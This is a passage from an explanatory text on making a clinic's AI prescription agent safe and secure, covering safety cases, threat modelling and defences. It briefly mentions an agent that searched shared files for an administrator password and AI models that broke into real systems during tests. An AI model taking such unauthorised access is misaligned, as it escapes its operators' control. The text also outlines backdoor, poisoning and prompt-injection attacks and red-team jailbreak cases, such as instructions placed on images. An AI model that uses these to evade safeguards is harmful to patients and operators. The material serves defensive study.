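AMLAS fits the letter reader better than the agent's language model. Paterson and colleagues say they are mainly concerned with traditional components, such as image classifiers, and not large language models. Another company trained the language model, and the supplier probably has no access to the training data, so it could not do most of the third stage. It could still set requirements for the agent, test it on realistic requests and put independent checks around it.

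### Controls on the agent's behaviour

As one control, the supplier can train the model on many examples of correct renewals, refusals and requests that it should pass to a clinician. Training makes correct behavior more likely but doesn't guarantee it, and some limits need to hold every time. A conventional program can enforce such a limit by rejecting any order for a drug outside the approved list, whatever the model produces. Hawkins and colleagues allow engineers to set less demanding requirements for a learned component when another component provides this kind of backup.

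The agent also needs a way to refuse when it is uncertain. Doctronic's agent must pass a request to a physician when information conflicts, when the case is complex or when symptoms suggest a problem with the drug. Such a rule can fail when the agent has no sign that anything is missing. In the metformin case, the table contained a normal result and nothing contradicted it. Checking for unread documents is more dependable here than measuring the model's confidence.

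Human approval before an order goes out can prevent harm, but only if the reviewer has better information than the agent or notices something it overlooked. A physician who sees only the agent's summary, with last year's normal result, will probably approve the metformin too. Hawkins and colleagues also warn about automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a computer's output. The clinic could reduce both problems by showing reviewers the original documents and occasionally testing them with orders that contain known errors.

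Reviewing an order after it has gone out delays the patient less, but the review is less useful the faster the drug can do harm. The clinic can phone a patient who collected metformin yesterday and tell her to stop taking it, but a drug that causes a severe allergic reaction may injure her with the first tablet.

The clinic needs a fallback for when the agent fails or someone switches it off. Shutting the agent down stops it from making new wrong renewals, but patients would still run out of tablets, so the clinic must keep enough trained staff to process requests by hand. The shutdown procedure should also cover orders that the agent has sent but the pharmacy has not yet filled. Managers should decide in advance what would make them stop the agent, such as one serious injury or a set number of wrong renewals in a week, because stopping will be harder once the clinic depends on it.

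### Utah's staged release

Staged release lets a company find problems while few patients use the system and physicians still check its work. Nolla's pilot will run for a year, until 5 October 2027, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). Adults can get creams and other topical treatments for acne without an office visit. The system chooses from preapproved treatments using photographs of the face and structured clinical data. It does not treat severe acne or offer oral drugs.

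A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. In the second stage, covering 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews each day's prescriptions afterwards. After that, physicians check a weekly sample. Doctronic's agreement has the same three stages with larger numbers, although its drugs can generally do more damage than acne creams.

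| | Doctronic: renewals | Nolla: first acne prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Physician approves every prescription beforehand | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Physician reviews every prescription afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | 500 patients in the second stage |
| Physician checks a sample | 5–10% each month | A sample each week |
| Main limits | About 190 drugs, existing prescriptions only | Topical treatments, adults only, no severe acne |

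A patient count alone is a poor reason to move to the next stage, since a system could reach its 100th patient with an unsolved problem. Even 100 cases without an error give only limited evidence about rare errors. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) states that Doctronic must show consistent safety before it advances. Its agreement lists measures of safety, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no passing threshold.

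Agreement rates need a comparison, because physicians disagree with one another. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations. If two clinicians agree with each other about as often, the remaining disagreements may be ordinary differences of opinion. If clinicians almost always agree with each other, many of those disagreements may be mistakes. In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*, the state expects companies to publish how often human reviewers disagree with the AI, alongside a measured rate of disagreement between humans.

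Doctronic's pilot was still in its first stage after about three months, and neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*). The company rated the cases where its system and physicians disagreed as no more than "minor-to-moderate risk". A physician had to authorise every request, so these results describe the agent and the physicians together and are weaker evidence of what would happen if the agent worked alone.

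Some doctors opposed the pilot from the start. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued in a letter that every refill requires a fresh clinical assessment, and that patients who keep refilling without one may stay on unsuitable treatment for months or years. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter, which recommended suspending the pilot immediately. The state refused because physicians were reviewing every decision. That is a good reason during the first stage, but the objection will be stronger when physicians check only a sample.

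The pilots also depend on legal exceptions. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that state and federal laws do not technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions. Utah waived its own rules, and the federal Food and Drug Administration signalled that it did not plan to intervene. Law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state cannot waive federal requirements and questioned whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs federal review.

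### How a safety case ties claims to evidence

This work produces test results, medical advice, design documents and records of decisions. A safety case organises them into an argument that the system is safe enough for its stated use. Engineers often draw it as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation. They put the main claim at the top and divide it into smaller and smaller claims until they can support each one with evidence. They also record the context and assumptions the argument depends on.

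The clinic's main claim might be that its agent poses no unacceptable risk when it renews metformin prescriptions. The engineers could support this claim with three smaller ones.

| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never renews without a recent, readable kidney result | Review and tests of the program that blocks the order | Staff can override the program without giving a reason |
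| The letter reader finds newer results in scanned letters | Verification results from AMLAS | A laboratory starts using a new form |
| Clinicians decide referred requests before patients run out | Waiting times during a trial period | The trial avoided holidays and staff shortages |

The argument also assumes that the clinic receives all of a patient's kidney results. If another hospital keeps some of them, the main claim can be false even though the evidence for all three smaller claims is sound. Writing the assumption down lets a reviewer question it. Paterson and colleagues also warn that reusing an argument from another system can be dangerous. A supplier that sold the same agent to a large hospital would have to check every claim again, because the hospital's laboratories and staffing would differ.

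The main objection to safety cases is that a company can write one to justify a decision it has already made. People who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, as Leveson has long complained. The argument's structure may encourage this, since an AMLAS safety case begins with the claim that the component meets its requirements. In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the people responsible for its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the case as paperwork.

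Defenders reply that any safety document can be biased, and that critics can at least see from a safety case which evidence is supposed to support which claim. Hawkins and colleagues also want engineers to build the case while they develop the component, when they can still change the data, the model or the requirements after a failed test. This is a reasonable answer if the engineers search for evidence against their claims and an independent reviewer can delay or refuse the release. Without such a reviewer, a company could follow the whole method and still ignore an inconvenient result. The clinic could ask its supplier what it changed in the agent because of the safety case. If the supplier changed nothing, it may well have written the case after deciding to sell the agent.

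## What work does the security requirement call for?

The clinic's agent could make sound medical decisions on every honest request and still send painkillers to a criminal. To prevent this, the supplier's engineers work out who might attack the agent and decide what must stay impossible even during an attack. They also have to protect the parts that other companies built. Some attacks exploit the way models learn, but many need only a stolen password or a flaw in ordinary software.

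### A threat model for the prescription agent

*Security-First AI* (Tallam, 2025) describes a threat model as a set of assumptions about an adversary's goals, capabilities and access to the system. Engineers usually start by listing the assets, which here include the patient records, the agent's credentials and the renewal function. They should also list the supplier's written instructions to the model, the list of approved drugs and the logs, because anyone who could change these could alter orders or hide them.

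The engineers then list the adversaries and what each can do.

| Adversary | Goal | What the adversary can do |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider | Opioids to resell | Write to the clinic as often as he likes, using a real patient's name and date of birth |
| Criminal gang | Records to hold for ransom | Buy stolen passwords and exploit known software flaws |
| Receptionist | Opioids to resell | Log in legitimately and see how the clinic handles orders |
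| Intruder at a supplier | Access to many clinics at once | Change software that the clinic will install |

Next, they look for the places where untrusted content enters, including patients' messages, attachments, laboratory letters, error messages from the pharmacy's system and software updates. Some content takes effect long after it arrives. If the clinic saves a patient's message in her record, the agent may read it again at her next renewal, when it looks like one of the clinic's own notes.

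A trust boundary is a line in the design where data or commands pass from a less trusted part to a more trusted one. The clinic has one between the internet and its inbox. But the model reads the messages in the inbox, so whoever wrote a message can influence what the model does. The engineers therefore need another boundary between the model and the conventional program that places orders. That program should treat every order from the model as one that a stranger may have written.

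Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised STRIDE at Microsoft in 1999 as a checklist of six kinds of threat, named for their initials. Engineers consider each kind of threat for every part of the system and every connection between parts.

| Category | What the victim loses | Threat to the prescription agent |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Certainty about who someone is | An outsider writes as a patient and has her drug sent to another pharmacy |
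| Tampering | Integrity | An intruder adds a drug to the approved list |
| Repudiation | Proof of who did what | The receptionist denies placing an order, and the log names only the agent |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | A planted instruction makes the agent quote another patient's record |
| Denial of service | Availability | A program sends thousands of false renewal requests |
| Elevation of privilege | Limits on what each user may do | A patient's message makes the agent use powers that only staff should have |

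One attack can fit several categories. The outsider's forged notice from the clinic's staff, for example, involves both spoofing and elevation of privilege. The overlap does little harm, because the checklist is for finding threats, not sorting them.

STRIDE doesn't rank the threats. The scores that engineers use for broken parts are a poor guide here, since an attack that nobody has tried can become common within days of the first success. It makes more sense to compare what an attacker would gain with what an attempt would cost him. A false message costs almost nothing and could bring in a month's supply of opioids, so the engineers should deal with the spoofing threat early. They can turn it into a requirement:

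*The ordering program must send renewals only to the pharmacy on the patient's file. Before anyone changes that pharmacy, the clinic must phone the patient on a number that has been on file for at least 30 days.*

The 30 days matter because an outsider might otherwise change the phone number first. To test the first sentence, a tester can bypass the model and give the ordering program a hundred orders that name other pharmacies. The program fails if it sends even one to the wrong place. The test assumes the attacker already controls everything the model writes, so the result doesn't depend on how cleverly the tester words a message.

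The information disclosure threat leads to another requirement:

*While the agent handles a request, its credentials must open only the record of the patient who logged in to make it.*

To check the security requirement, a tester logs in as one invented patient and uses the agent's credentials to ask for another's record. The record system must refuse and log the attempt. This protection depends on the login, because a thief with a patient's password could still see her record. The clinic could ask for a one-time code as well.

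A threat model can go out of date quickly. The UK government's Code requires a new analysis whenever an organisation adds or changes a setting. If the clinic started to accept photographs of pill bottles, an attacker could write instructions on the label. The Code also asks developers to manage the risk from functions the system doesn't need, such as the ability to read images when the task involves only text.

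The method's main weakness is that engineers can overlook an adversary. The table above omits a patient's former husband who knows her password and wants to find out about her treatment. He has few technical skills and no interest in opioids, so defences against the four adversaries it lists might not stop him.

### Attacks on the learned parts

NIST's current taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, published in March 2025, classifies them by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge, and by the stage at which the attack happens. In a "white-box" attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its training data, while in a "black-box" attack, the attacker can do little more than send inputs and see the answers. The taxonomy doesn't cover ordinary mistakes by a model or conventional break-ins to the computers that run one.

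An evasion attack alters an input so that a trained model misclassifies it, and the change is often too small for a person to notice. Researchers have fooled road-sign classifiers with black and white stickers, and face recognition systems with printed eyeglass frames. Recent black-box attacks, which work without access to the model's internals, typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

Real attackers often use cruder methods than calculating the best alteration. NIST describes a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages that marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. Researchers found 100 evasion attempts among them, in which the attackers had mostly cropped, masked or blurred images. Someone who wanted to fool the clinic's letter reader would probably just print a false laboratory letter.

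NIST considers three defences against evasion the most promising:

- In adversarial training, developers add altered inputs with the correct labels to the training data.
- In randomised smoothing, the system classifies many copies of an input with random noise added and gives the most common answer. This guarantees that sufficiently small changes will not alter the result.
- In formal verification, engineers prove mathematically that no change below a certain size can alter the answer, though the method is hard to apply to large models.

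The first two usually make a model less accurate on genuine inputs, and all of them need extra computation. They protect against small changes to a genuine input, so they would not help with a letter that is entirely false. The clinic would have to get results directly from the laboratory over an authenticated connection.

A poisoning attack corrupts a model during training. Some poisoning makes the model worse at everything, and developers usually notice the drop in accuracy. Targeted poisoning, which changes the answers to only a few chosen inputs, is much harder to notice. In a backdoor attack, the model behaves normally until a trigger appears in its input. Researchers demonstrated this in 2017 by adding a small patch to some training images and changing their labels. The trained classifier gave the attacker's chosen label to any image with the patch.

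Developers can look for suspicious examples before training and for signs of a trigger afterwards. Cleaning the data works better when the attacker has poisoned a lot of it, so a careful attacker poisons only a little. NIST cites a finding that distinguishing a backdoor from a natural feature of the data requires some assumption about the attack. Controlling where the data comes from is therefore at least as important as inspecting it.

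Model extraction copies a model through its normal interface. The attacker sends many queries and uses the answers to work out the model's parameters or, as in distillation, to train an imitation. The attacker can also practise evasion attacks on the imitation in private, since an input that fools one model often fools another. Developers can limit how many queries a customer sends and look for unusual patterns, but a patient attacker can spread the queries over many accounts.

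Other attacks reveal information about the training data. Membership inference shows whether a particular record was in it, and reconstruction recovers some of a record's content. Suppose the supplier trained its letter reader only on letters about patients with kidney disease. Anyone who could show that a letter about a particular woman was in the training set would learn that she has kidney disease.

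The strongest general defence is differential privacy, which limits how much one person's record can affect the trained model. Let *D* and *D′* be two sets of data that differ in one person's record, and let *M* be a training procedure that includes some randomness. The procedure is ε-differentially private if, for every set of possible results *S*,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that the woman's record was used. Studying the model can raise his estimate to at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε). With ε = 0.1 the limit is about 52%, so he learns almost nothing. With ε = 1 it is 73%, and with ε = 5 it is over 99%, which is hardly any protection. Developers get a smaller ε by adding more noise during training, which tends to reduce accuracy. The same noise can protect against targeted poisoning, because a few poisoned records can't change the model much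 either.

In NIST's taxonomy and the European security draft, prompt injection also includes instructions that an attacker types in directly. Planted instructions can compromise any of the three security properties. At the clinic, they could stop the agent from working, change an order or make the agent reveal a record.

### Filters and permissions against prompt injection

The supplier can train the model to ignore instructions in patients' messages, mark those messages clearly as data and use another model to look for planted commands. These measures make attacks harder, but they can't give the same assurance as Alice and Bob's secret key, because the model still has to judge from the text alone whether a staff notice is genuine.

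Some cryptography has a mathematical proof of security, but NIST notes that widely used learning algorithms do not. Developers mostly adopt defences because they appear to work, and a new kind of attack may defeat them. One chatbot refused to give harmful information when the request contained a forbidden word in plain English, but gave it when the word was drawn with typed characters. A filter that stops 99 attempts out of 100 may still be weak, because the attacker can send another message for free.

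The supplier therefore has to plan for instructions that get through. If the agent can read every record, order any drug and email anyone, a single message could make it send the clinic's whole patient list to a stranger. If the agent meets the two requirements above, the same message can still fool the model, but it can expose at most one patient's record, and any drugs it obtains will go to that patient's usual pharmacy.

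The supplier could also use two language models, one to read messages and one to act on them. The programmer Simon Willison proposed a similar design in 2023. At the clinic, the first model would read the patient's message but have no tools. It would fill in a form with fixed fields, such as the drug and the date, and a conventional program would check each field. The second model could use tools but would see only the checked form. An attacker could still put a false date in the form, so the ordering program would have to compare the date with the dispensing record.

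Permissions can't replace filters entirely. A planted instruction might make the agent tell a patient to stop taking her heart drug, and no access rule can distinguish a true sentence from a false one. Strict permissions also inconvenience honest patients, such as someone who has just moved and must wait for a phone call before she can use a nearby pharmacy.

### Controls from training data to incident response

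Security work on data starts with provenance, a record of where the data came from. For public training data, the UK government's Code recommends recording at least the source, such as a web address, and the date of collection. This record does not detect poisoned data, but if someone later reports that an attacker altered a web page, the developer can check whether the model was trained on it.

The Code also requires developers to publish cryptographic hashes of the model components they supply to others. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and it is impractical to make a different file with the same hash. A supplier that downloads a model can compute its hash and compare it with the published value. However, an attacker who controls the download page can replace both the file and its hash, much as Eve replaced the message and its checksum. The developer should therefore sign the hash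 with a secret key. A valid signature proves only who released the file, so a model that its developer trained on poisoned data would still pass the check.

The Code requires anyone who uses a poorly documented model to justify the choice in writing and add controls to reduce the risk. Organisations must also repeat evaluations on released models before using them. Some formats for storing models can run hidden code when a program opens the file. Formats that store only numbers avoid this. For ordinary software libraries, the supplier should keep a list of every component and its version, so that it can check within minutes whether the agent uses a library with a newly announced flaw.

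Developers should build the agent in an environment separate from the one that serves patients. The Code requires this separation and allows non-public training data only in the training and development environments. A second person should review each change before release. This includes changes to the agent's written instructions, since one new line telling the model to obey notices from staff could do as much damage as a software flaw.

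Once the agent is running, engineers apply least privilege, which means giving each part only the access its task needs. *Unpacking the Salesloft Incident* (Foulger, 2026) describes a large data theft campaign in 2025 against users of Salesloft, a sales platform. The attackers used stolen OAuth tokens belonging to Drift, an AI chat agent. An OAuth token is a digital key that lets one program act inside another, so a thief who has one does not need to trick the agent. The prescription agent's tokens should therefore expire quickly and work only from the clinic's own servers.

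Isolation limits what the agent can reach if its credentials are compromised or its judgement fails. The clinic could run the agent in a closed environment that connects only to the record system, the pharmacy and the model developer. In the earlier example, an agent searched shared files for an administrator password. Isolation would have put those files out of its reach. Engineers don't need to predict whether an attacker or the model itself will start such a search, because the same barrier stops both.

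The clinic's logs should show which documents the agent read, what orders it placed and whose request it was handling. Otherwise the receptionist's order would look like any other. The agent must not be able to edit the logs, and the clinic must also protect them because they contain medical information.

When staff discover an attack, they need to know who can revoke the agent's credentials, who will phone the pharmacy to hold recent orders and how patients will get their medicine in the meantime. The Code requires organisations to test their incident and recovery plans, and recommends keeping a known good version of the system to restore. This version should be older than the attack, so the clinic needs backups from several dates.

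### RAND's five levels for model weights

The clinic cannot protect the model weights, because only the model's developer has them. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, defines five security levels according to which attackers a developer can probably stop. Its estimates of each attacker's resources are rough.

| Level | Attackers it should mostly stop | Typical size of the operation |
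|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

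Google DeepMind recommends level 2 for models that could help substantially with biological weapons. According to the table, a developer at that level should be able to stop a lone professional but may well lose the weights to a criminal syndicate. Insiders first appear in the table at level 3, because an employee with legitimate access is already past the outer defences.

To reach the higher levels, a developer keeps the weights on a few closely monitored computers, lets fewer people access them, and encrypts them even while the model is running. It can also limit how fast data leaves the building. A thief could copy 2 terabytes of weights in about 33 minutes over a connection that carries 1 gigabyte a second. If the developer's hardware limits outgoing data to 1 megabyte a second, copying them takes 23 days, which gives the monitoring staff much longer to notice. The model can still serve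 users under this limit because its answers are tiny compared with its weights. Nevo and colleagues thought level 5 would take years of work and help from national security agencies.

AI agents make the RAND estimates harder to use. Yildirim (2026), in *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic*, mentions a hacker who reportedly used AI agents to break into more than 100 business websites over several weeks. One person working for several weeks matches the level 2 attacker, but few people could have attacked so many targets alone in 2024. The case suggests that developers should judge attackers by what they can now achieve, not by how many people they employ. It doesn't show that level 2 defences would fail, because ordinary websites are much easier to break into than systems that store model weights.

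Even if a restricted model's weights were perfectly protected, people could gain access to the model in other ways. In April 2026, a group reportedly gained access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which the company had restricted to selected organisations. According to Hackread's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic’s Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach*, the group guessed the model's web address from the pattern of earlier ones, exploited shared accounts and access keys belonging to outside security testers, and had help from someone working for a contractor. A company can close such an account once it discovers the intrusion, but it can't take back copied weights. Shared accounts delay that discovery, though, because it is hard to tell which user is the intruder.

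### The October 2026 intrusion at Anthropic

In October 2026, the security start-up Cathedral reported that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal business systems in less than 12 hours. Four former staff members of the US Department of Government Efficiency had founded Cathedral a few months earlier. The agents were taking part in Anthropic's programme that rewards outside researchers for finding vulnerabilities. Chowdhary (2026) explains in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* that the agents got in through flaws in software that Anthropic had bought from other companies for tasks such as sales and administration, not through the Claude model.

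According to Cathedral's draft report, the agents reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models. The report describes "weaknesses in ordinary enterprise software" as a danger to even the most advanced organisations. The start-up says it followed good research practice and accessed as little data as possible.

Anthropic confirms that the researchers entered a limited set of sales, human resources and IT systems. These contained business contact details for customers and partners, and some basic user account records. The company says the researchers did not reach customers' conversations with Claude, the source code or the model weights. Yildirim reports that, according to Anthropic, the researchers also spent several days trying to break into its own software before they turned to the tools it had bought from other companies. This is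 compatible with Cathedral's figure of 12 hours if Cathedral counted only the successful route.

The two companies disagree more sharply about what the intrusion means. Cathedral sees a serious gap between the abilities of new attackers and the defences around important American technology. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security and of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it did. Both have a commercial interest in the dispute, since Cathedral sells AI security tools and Anthropic needs customers to trust it with their data.

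Alex Stamos, chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the report at the *Washington Post*'s invitation and concluded that the researchers had found a significant problem. In his view, outside applications connected to company systems are a risk for everyone, but Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026).

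This was a failure of security without any failure in the model's behaviour. Claude gave no harmful answer and nobody had to jailbreak it, so tests of its safeguards would not have revealed the flaws. The failure was only partial. Europa Press' *Agentes de IA de una 'startup' acceden a Anthropic* (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that its monitoring detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it and that it cut off access the same day. Anthropic found no evidence that anyone else had used the flaws, disabled the affected software until the suppliers confirmed their repairs, and informed federal officials.

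If Anthropic's account is right, the separation between its business systems and its weights held. But a foreign intelligence service could still use the exposed salaries and job offers to choose which employees to bribe, and the internal messages to learn who works on the most valuable models. The word "some" in Anthropic's statement also implies that the monitoring missed part of the activity. Neither company has named the suppliers or the flaws, so other customers cannot check whether they are exposed too.

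The clinic could have the same weakness without knowing it. If the company that sends its appointment reminders holds a key to the patient records, a thief who breaks into that company can read the records without sending the prescription agent a message.

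## How do developers look for vulnerabilities before release?

Before the prescription agent goes live, the supplier can look for weaknesses such as the reminder company's key to the patient records. Developers combine several techniques because flaws in code, bought components and a model's behaviour show up in different ways.

### Code, components and model files

In a code review, a second programmer reads a change before it goes into the product and checks it against a description of what the code should do. She might notice that the ordering program checks the pharmacy when the model creates an order, but not when staff edit the order later. People are good at finding this kind of flaw because it requires knowing the clinic's rule about pharmacies, but they have more trouble reading two thousand changed lines in an afternoon.

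Static analysis tools examine code without running it. Many trace data from places where outsiders can supply it, such as a patient's message, to places where it can do damage, such as a database command. If nothing along the way checks the data, the tool reports a possible vulnerability. Static analysis can follow paths through the code that ordinary tests rarely reach, such as the handling of unusual errors, but it also raises many false alarms.

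The tool cannot trace a message through the language model, since the code does not show how the message will influence the model's answer. The supplier can work around this by marking everything the model writes as untrusted input. The tool can then report any route by which an order could reach the pharmacy without going through the ordering program's checks. Similar scanners search code and shared files for passwords, and one would probably have found the old administrator password that the agent used in the earlier example.

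A dependency scanner compares a list of the software's components and versions with public databases of known vulnerabilities. It is fast enough to run after every change. It cannot find a flaw that nobody has reported or check a component missing from the list, and it may flag a flaw in a function that the agent never uses.

A model-file scanner looks for hidden code, which some file formats can contain. It reads the file as data and lists the operations that opening it would trigger. An operation that starts another program or contacts the internet is suspicious. Attackers can disguise these operations, so a format that stores only numbers is still safer. Neither measure reveals a backdoor in the weights, because the backdoor's numbers look like any others.

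### Fuzzing and penetration tests

Developers can look for vulnerabilities by fuzzing, which means feeding a program many malformed inputs. A fuzzer usually starts with valid samples, such as scanned laboratory letters, and changes them at random. It runs the program on each one and watches for crashes, endless loops and memory errors. Many fuzzers also record which parts of the code each input reaches and make further changes to inputs that reach new parts. Programmers get a file that reproduces each fault, which they can use to check their repair. Even crude fuzzing can find faults. In 1990, Barton Miller and colleagues reported that random characters had crashed between a quarter and a third of the utility programs on the versions of Unix they tried.

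Fuzzing misses mistakes that look like normal operation. If the clinic's import program stores a letter under the wrong patient, nothing crashes. A tester can set the fuzzer to report any record whose patient number doesn't match the one on the letter, but nobody can write such a simple rule to check whether a renewal is medically sound.

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system. The testers and the system's owner first agree on written rules of engagement, which cover the systems to attack, the dates, forbidden actions and whom to call if something breaks. The testers then gather information, scan for openings, exploit what they find and try to move from one system to the next. Afterwards, they report how to reproduce each attack and, ideally, return to test the repairs.

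This method can show that several minor flaws add up to a serious one. For example, an error page might reveal the format of usernames, an old account might have a weak password, and that account might give access to patient records. But testers have limited time and must stay within the scope of their contract. If it covers only the clinic's own computers, they will not test the reminder company's systems, which would require that company's permission. They should also use a copy of the clinic's system with invented patients and no connection to outside computers, since AI models have broken into real companies' systems during tests.

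### Tests of the learned parts

Testers can attack the letter reader in the ways described in the previous section. To test for evasion, they take letters that the model reads correctly and look for the smallest change that makes it fail. They can calculate which change will do the most damage if they have access to the model's internals. Otherwise, they can try many changes and compare the answers. These tests identify models that fail after small changes, but they miss attacks outside the limits the testers chose, such as a letter that is false from the start.

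Testing for poisoning is harder, because the testers do not know what trigger an attacker would choose. They can search for a small pattern that pushes many different inputs towards the same answer. They can also poison a copy of the training data and see whether the supplier's checks detect it. Either way, they may miss a kind of trigger that nobody considered.

Testers check for extraction by querying the model as a customer would, training an imitation on the answers and measuring how often the two models agree. They also note whether the supplier's monitoring detected the queries. They test for membership inference by comparing the model's confidence on letters from its training data with its confidence on similar letters it has never seen. If they can tell the two groups apart better than by guessing, the model reveals something about its training data. A failed attempt is only weak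 evidence of privacy, because someone else may have a better method.

### Testing an agent for prompt injection

To test an agent, testers pair an ordinary task with a hostile aim. They ask the prescription agent to process a renewal in a simulated clinic and hide an instruction in something it reads, such as the patient's message, a laboratory letter or an error message from the pharmacy. Some tests should plant the instruction in a note that the agent will not read until the patient's next renewal. The testers then check the simulated pharmacy's orders and the access logs to see whether the attack succeeded.

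They also check whether the agent completed the renewal, since an agent that refuses every request would resist every attack. They should run the same renewals without an attack to see how much ordinary work the defences block.

The supplier should run the attacks both with and without the ordering program's checks. Suppose 8 of 100 planted instructions fool the model, but the ordering program blocks all 8 orders. If the supplier tested only the complete system, it would see no failures and might not realise how much depends on one program. Testing only the model could lead it to spend months on better training when the ordering program already blocks the resulting orders.

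A fixed list of attacks becomes less useful once developers have adjusted their filters to it, so testers need to know the defences and write new attacks against them, as a determined outsider would. Testers can still miss an input channel that is missing from the simulation.

### Microsoft's red team

In manual red teaming, people act as adversaries against a system and change their approach as they learn how it responds. They can notice kinds of harm that no list mentions. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes the work of Microsoft's AI red team, formed in 2018. By October 2024, the team had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products.

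The team describes each attack or failure in five parts. The table applies them to the forged staff notice at the clinic.

| Part | Meaning | At the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| System | The complete model or application under test | The agent, with its tools and ordering program |
| Actor | The person whom the testers imitate | An outsider who wants opioids |
| Tactics, techniques and procedures | The stages, methods and repeatable steps of the attack | Sending a message that contains a false notice |
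| Weakness | The vulnerability that makes it possible | The model confuses the patient's text with the staff's instructions |
| Impact | What happens as a result | The outsider collects another patient's drug |

The actor can be an attacker or an ordinary user who runs into a failure by accident. The team imitates both, so the same description would work for the patient whose kidney result is in an unread letter. Bullwinkel and colleagues use "safety" mainly for illegal or harmful content, such as hate speech or encouragement of self-harm. This is narrower than the usual engineering meaning, and a wrong metformin order would not obviously count. They think harmful content is probably worse when an innocent user triggers it than when an attacker has to force it out of the model.

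The team recommends starting from the possible impact and working backwards to the attacks. A model that summarises patient records needs different tests from the same model used for creative writing. The choice of tests also depends on the model's abilities. Testing a small model with instructions in an encoding it cannot read would waste time, but a larger model may decode and follow them.

Several of the published cases involved simple methods or ordinary software:

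- A video-processing service used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video program. A specially made video file could cause the service to send requests to Microsoft's internal computers. The product team updated FFmpeg and isolated it from the network. A dependency scan could probably have flagged the old version.
- A model that reads images usually refused harmful requests in typed text but often complied when testers put the instructions on an image. The testers did not need access to the model's internals.
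- In one operation, testers wrote prompts in a less widely used language to discover the names of internal functions. They then planted instructions that made the model write a script using those functions, and ran the script to extract private data. All the prompts were handmade.

Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude from this experience that basic techniques often work as well as attacks calculated from a model's internals, and sometimes better. They do not report how often each kind succeeded, and Microsoft chose which cases to publish, so the size of the advantage is unknown. The advice to test the complete system is still well supported, because testing the model alone could not have found the FFmpeg flaw.

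The team also attacked and repaired Microsoft's Phi-3 language models in repeated rounds. A repair can introduce a new weakness, so one round is not enough. Bullwinkel and colleagues do not expect this process to eliminate prompt injection. They advise developers to assume that a model given untrusted input can produce any output, and to try to make attacks cost more than attackers earn from them.

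### Automated red teaming and its judge

A few people cannot try thousands of attacks by hand, so developers automate some of the work. In automated red teaming, a program proposes attacks on the system under test, and a judge scores the outcome. PyRIT, a tool that Microsoft's team built and released publicly, contains collections of prompts, converters that reword or encode them, several attack strategies and a choice of scorers.

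The attack program starts with a goal, such as getting the agent to send a drug to a different pharmacy. It may vary prompts from a collection, or use another language model to read the agent's replies and adjust the next attempt. PyRIT can use models without safeguards to write the attacks, since an ordinary model might refuse. The system under test should have the same model version, instructions, tools and filters as the product. Otherwise testers may spend time on flaws that users will never encounter and miss the ones they will.

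The judge is often a language model too, and its mistakes can change the result more than the attacks do. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, distinguish false positives, in which a judge reports a success that did not happen, from false negatives, in which it misses a real one. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 attacks succeed. The judge recognises 18 of them but wrongly flags 5% of the 980 failures, which is 49. It reports:

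18 + 49 = 67 successes, or 6.7%, when the true figure is 2%

Nearly three quarters of the reported successes are false. When most attacks fail, even a low false positive rate can produce more false successes than real ones. Missed successes matter more when many attacks succeed. If 400 of 1,000 attacks work and the judge misses 30% of those 400, it detects only 280, so the system looks safer than it is.

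The judge's errors get worse when the attack program learns from the scores. If the judge scores long, confident nonsense as dangerous advice, the program will produce more and more prompts that lead to nonsense. If the judge scores harmful answers in Spanish as harmless, the program will stop trying Spanish. The testers would then get false alarms and miss a real weakness in the model's Spanish answers.

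Bullwinkel and colleagues found that language models judge simple matters well, such as whether a reply contains hate speech, but are less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons, so the team relies on experts for those subjects. At the clinic, a pharmacist should check a sample of the replies that the judge passed as well as some that it flagged. When testing actions, the testers often don't need a judge, because the simulated pharmacy's records show whether the drug went to the wrong place.

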